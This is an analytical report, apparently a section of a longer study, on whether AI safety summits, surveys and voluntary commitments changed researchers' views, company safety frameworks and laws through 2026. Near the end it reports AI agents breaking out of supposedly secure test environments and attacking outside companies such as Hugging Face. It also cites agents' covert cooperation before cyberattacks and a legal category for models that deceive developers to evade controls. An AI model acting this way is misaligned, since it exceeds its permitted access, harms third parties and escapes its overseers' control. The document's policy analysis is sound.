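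Some researchers do study these subjects, but their near absence from the conferences shows that the ordinary academic system has taken up only part of the program. One cause is that reviewers prefer results they can measure on existing systems, and fashion may be another. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on safety and security and got only 53 responses, warns that newcomers without guidance may follow the most visible laboratories. Participants at the 2025 Singapore meeting tried to provide such guidance, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has since updated their list, but both came too late to have much influence on the papers counted here.

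### What researchers say they want

Papers show what people did. Surveys can show whether researchers' opinions changed as well, and whether they changed at the same time.

In 2016 a survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with the level at the time. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 47% thought it should have more priority. The paper also describes a similar survey from autumn 2019, in which a strong majority thought it should have more. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which uses the 2019 survey, reports that the researchers wrote to all 2,652 authors they could contact from the two conferences' 2018 meetings and that 524 (20%) responded.

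Attitudes appear to have changed a lot in those three years, which included the Asilomar principles and the first regular workshops. But *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* itself cautions that the two surveys may have defined safety differently. Respondents seem to have understood the term very broadly. In 2019, 15% described themselves as very familiar with AI safety, which the questionnaire defined as having worked on it, yet only 0.5% of main-track papers the next year were about safety in the narrow sense.

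The best later evidence is an October 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published in six leading venues, using 18,459 working addresses and offering $50 for a response, and received 2,778 responses (15%). Of the 1,329 respondents asked how much priority safety research should have, 70% wanted it to have more. Half of them saw a version of the question that listed work on bias among the examples of safety research, which made no detectable difference to the answers.

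Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and again in 2023 whether AI safety deserved more priority. Support rose a good deal between the first two surveys. In the fourteen months before the third, researchers saw the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the statement on extinction, and they moved their forecast of when machines will outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047. Yet support for giving safety more priority rose only slightly.

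Opinion therefore shifted before ChatGPT, and publications shifted after it. This fits the idea that the early meetings and workshops helped make safety respectable but didn't give most researchers a reason to work on it, and that language models later did. It doesn't prove the idea, because AlphaGo and other advances in deep learning also came between 2016 and 2022 and could explain the shift in opinion. Unchanged answers can also hide a change in opinion, because respondents were asked whether safety should get more priority than it had at the time. Someone who gives the same answer after a large rise in funding is asking for more than before.

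Other answers show that researchers can respect a problem without committing to work on it. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced machine may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Among respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. In Deephouse's terms, the subject was legitimate but did not have especially high status.

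### Two surveys that seem to disagree

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report very different results in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take a survey that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs. They conclude that researchers see AI much more as a normal technology than the public debate suggests.

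They also criticize the 2023 survey for asking people to estimate the probability of human extinction, arguing that the question treats AI researchers as prophets and hides their uncertainty. They note that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends its survey by pointing out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. It also criticizes the other survey's response rate, which it puts at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are roughly right, because 7.6% includes all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire and 4% includes only the 4,260 whose answers the researchers used. Either way, more than nine in ten of those invited did not take part, so the sample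 could easily be unusual.

The results conflict less than the researchers' views do. A person can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fake news, which is certain to happen. The open question measures what people think of first, and for most researchers in 2024 that was not loss of control, even after two summits. A fifth of the answers concerned malicious use or misuse, but only some of these would count as AI safety. Complaints about profit-hungry corporations, for example, would not.

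Familiarity with the field's ideas may explain part of the divide. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a small survey of 111 experts, found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. The paper suggests that learning the concepts may change how people judge the risk. It is just as plausible that the worry comes first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. If many experts still did not know the basic concepts ten years after the Puerto Rico conference, the events had made the field's name much better known than its arguments.

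Researchers' opinions may have shifted again since then. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found researchers split over the pace of AI: 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The questions differed, and a different mix of respondents could explain some of the gap. Still, a majority for slowing down would have been very surprising in 2023.

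## Did the events change what AI companies do?

Safety papers presented at a conference don't necessarily change how companies train or release models. But companies made promises at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and some are specific enough to compare with what the companies did afterwards.

### What the companies promised

At Bletchley in November 2023, executives from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta met with several governments to discuss testing. According to the chair's statement published by the UK government, they "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test models before and after release. No company committed to handing over a model for testing or to holding back one that failed. The UK government still presented the agreement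 to the press as a move away from leaving safety judgments to the companies alone.

Sixteen companies went much further in Seoul six months later, at least on paper. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to do four things:

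1. Assess the risks of its most capable models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them.
3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot bring the risk down.

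For example, a company might set a threshold at the ability to guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. If tests showed that a new model had this ability, the company would have to protect the model from theft and add safeguards that reliably blocked such help. If these measures were not enough, it would have to keep the model off the market.

This is a serious promise, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. A company may also change its approach later if it announces the change and gives reasons. The text includes no penalty for breaking any part of the promise.

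### Who kept the promise?

The deadline was February 10, 2025. Nine days later, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR (the testing organization formerly called ARC Evals), uses a more lenient measure, counting only whether a framework exists. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework. Of the other eight, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework on a different subject, AI that runs on its devices.

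Publishing a framework did not guarantee that a company would follow it. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish such reports for all major public models that advanced the state of the art.

On August 29, the campaign group PauseAI published a letter from 60 British parliamentarians, who wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent", as quoted in TIME. They asked Google DeepMind to clarify its commitments on deployment and on cooperation with government testers, and to give a timeline for its safety reports, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). One signer, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned of "a dangerous race" if companies like Google treat such commitments as optional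 (PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025)).

Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, describes the report as delayed, so the dispute was about timing. The Seoul text gives companies some room on timing because it sets no date for reporting and does not define deployment. A company can argue that an early public trial doesn't count as deployment. But a safety report published after people have started using a model does little to help outsiders question the decision to release it.

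xAI, Musk's AI company, did something harder to defend. Its draft framework of February 2025 included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, whose performance on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share test results. This account comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It does not establish why xAI removed the thresholds, and a draft is weaker than a final policy. Still, people outside the company could no longer hold it to the numbers it had first chosen.

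### Grading the companies

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, studied only the twelve published frameworks. They scored each against 65 criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and marked down phrases such as "we may consider". The median company scored 18%. The criteria come mostly from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four groups of equal weight: finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing it, and assigning responsibility.

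The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades conduct more broadly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, current harms, whistleblowing and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. FLI averaged their grades within each area and then across the areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and 0 is an F. The table also includes the two 2025 editions, published in July and December.

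| Company | Signed in Seoul? | SaferAI score for framework | FLI, July 2025 | FLI, December 2025 | FLI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | 20% | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No framework | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No framework | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
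| xAI | Yes | 16% | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No framework | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

Whether a company signed is a poor guide to its grade. Mistral signed and came last in July 2026, below two Chinese companies that had not signed. Small changes in the FLI scores are even less informative. DeepSeek's score almost tripled in five months and then fell by half, though it never published a framework. FLI also changed what it measures in 2026, adding two indicators on serious incidents and military use.

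Neither assessor is entirely detached. FLI campaigned for a pause in 2023 and for a ban on superintelligence in 2025. Its index includes indicators for endorsing the 2025 statement and for answering FLI's survey. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's ranking with a score of 24%. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasoning for every score.

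Both assessments found companies very weak on loss of control, despite using different methods. SaferAI gave companies' plans for preventing loss of control a median score of 6%, and FLI's experts gave none of the nine companies better than a D+ for "existential safety". Loss of control was one of the dangers that the first summit had brought to the attention of heads of government. The companies have a partial excuse, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a system much more capable than today's.

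Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Many of the missing elements are ordinary management measures, such as an executive responsible for risk or an internal audit. Seven of the twelve frameworks had no role for internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable, typically relying on words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Under the text signed in Seoul, it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds, so even the companies that met the deadline mostly fell short of what they had signed.

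### Did Seoul produce the frameworks?

Some companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit opened. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists these three among the companies that had already published frameworks, and counts thirteen others that had only said they would.

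The nine remaining frameworks came after Seoul, most of them in early February 2025, just before the deadline. This timing is the best evidence that the summit mattered, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are unlikely to have all finished in the same fortnight by chance. It also supports the view of Velasco and colleagues that regular summits help to win commitments. In the terms used for field-configuring events, the Paris summit worked as a deadline for companies but not for governments.

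The European Union would have pushed some of these companies to write a framework later in 2025 anyway, so the Seoul summit may have affected when they wrote one more than whether they did. It probably had more effect on companies outside the leading group. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, have published no framework, although companies willing to write one were also more willing to sign.

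The early adopters wrote better frameworks on average, with a mean SaferAI score of 29%, compared with about 16% for the nine companies that came later. They had more time to revise their policies, and at least two had made safety part of their public identity from the start. Two later adopters, G42 and Meta, scored slightly above Google DeepMind. Still, the overall pattern suggests that the summit was better at getting companies to write frameworks than at getting them to make substantial commitments.

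Cases where a framework changed what a company released are harder to find. The most promising candidate is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in 2026. FLI's index counts it among systems that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. The Seoul signers had promised such restrictions. However, releasing a tool for breaking into almost every computer would have brought lawsuits and furious governments with or without a framework.

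### Promises that became weaker

Frameworks also changed after companies had published them. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from two companies. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in the August version it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as AI doubling the speed of progress between 2020 and 2024, but its next version referred only to "historical rates". The new version also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already created.

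Neither company clearly explained these changes. The Seoul commitments allowed companies to change their approach if they published their reasons, so the lack of a clear explanation is a problem even if the changes were sensible.

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its safety policy, which dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. According to FLI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. One of FLI's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took FLI's report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

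There is a reasonable argument for the retreat. If the most careful company stops and the others don't, a less careful one will develop the same dangerous capability a few months later. A fixed threshold can then do harm, because it removes the careful company from the frontier. The argument depends on competitors being close behind and willing to continue, and the companies have an obvious interest in believing that they are.

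The opposing argument is that companies can lower their standards together. Suppose each of four companies promises to be no more dangerous than the others. If one relaxes its rules, the other three can relax theirs without breaking their promises, and the first can then cite them to justify its own change. The promise not to deploy in the Seoul text was meant to prevent this by applying regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic followed the Seoul procedure by giving its reasons, but in its new policy it seems to promise less than the Seoul text required.

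By July 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had said they supported having the option to slow down or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. FLI notes that every offer depended on other companies stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. The companies had not said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge, and two and a half years of summits had not settled any of these questions.

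### From promise to law

When the companies signed in Seoul, Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to follow, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Laws in Europe, California and New York now use safety frameworks or require companies to report serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Mistral may therefore have a framework that the public cannot see. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission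 has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

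Both state laws count four kinds of event as critical incidents:

- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), causing death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

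The last two would have sounded like science fiction to most legislators a decade ago. At Bletchley, negotiators removed a line about systems that might seek influence and reduce human control. State lawmakers now require companies to report a closely related problem within days.

The timing doesn't support a direct link from the Seoul commitments to these laws. European governments gave the AI Act its final approval on May 21, 2024, the same day that Britain and South Korea announced the commitments. California legislators had introduced SB 1047 that February, and it already required developers to write safety protocols. SB 53 came a year after the governor vetoed that bill.

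The laws draw on the frameworks, a format that Anthropic and others had developed before the Seoul summit. The summit probably spread the format. Once most large American developers had published a framework, a legislator who wanted to require publication could say that the industry already did it. That would have made SB 53 easier to pass than a law that imposed something new, though no public record seems to show that this argument helped.

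The influence of law on companies is easier to document. In December 2025, a few weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which it later tied explicitly to SB 53 and the AI Act. FLI reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The laws also fill gaps in voluntary policies. OpenAI told FLI in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, but SB 53 now requires such notification regardless of company policy.

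A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found Anthropic's compliance framework less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. The European approach partly avoids this problem by setting criteria for what a framework must contain.

### Testing before release

At Bletchley, governments hoped that outsiders would test models before release. In 2026 the US government began to insist on it, for reasons that had little to do with the summits. Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, in June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request so that officials could assess it,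 and released it publicly on July 9.

The administration that did this had mocked talk of safety at the Paris summit. It changed course because a model could break into computers, and it acted under its existing powers over exports. The summits may have helped indirectly, since the American testing center dates from the week of the Bletchley summit, but officials would surely have found someone else to examine these models if the center hadn't existed.

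The new arrangement is stronger than the Bletchley one but less open. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). The White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. None has become law.

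Even good testing before release would miss some of the danger. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents had also broken into other companies' systems from test environments that were supposed to be secure. The Seoul commitments mention risks during training only "as appropriate", and most frameworks focus on public release. OpenAI told FLI that outside testers had finished their work on a model only after the company had used it widely in-house.

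### What stayed the same

Companies did not slow down. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025, and they planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's figures from October of that year. The companies broke no promise by doing this, because the summits never asked them to spend less or release fewer models. The 2023 pause letter did ask for a delay, but none followed.

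Companies' treatment of internal critics has not clearly improved either. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy, and FLI's reviewers found that several companies, including OpenAI, had not followed their policies. They criticized Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing the company.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 bears directly on the summit promises. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information. An outsider can't tell who is right. But the Seoul signers agreed to consider the results of independent evaluators, who depend on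 employees feeling free to talk to them. If employees are afraid to talk, a company can keep its written commitment and still learn less from outside testing.

### A limit on capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. This resembles the Seoul design of thresholds and safeguards, except that all companies would use the same thresholds. Shared thresholds would address the main excuse for weakening a framework, which is that competitors have not made the same promise.

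OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, or how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each word that actually comes next in a text of N words, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and researchers have used it for decades.

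Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. This is a strong objection, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous for their ability to carry out tasks rather than to predict text.

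No summit seems to have prompted this exchange. The last one, held nine months earlier in New Delhi, had not dealt with such limits. The July letter from AI company staff is more likely to have done so, since Kaplan's title borrows its phrase about pacing the frontier. But both companies had already endorsed a conditional pause before that letter appeared, and OpenAI had helped to word it. By November a government was also delaying the companies' releases, which gave them a practical reason to propose rules of their own.
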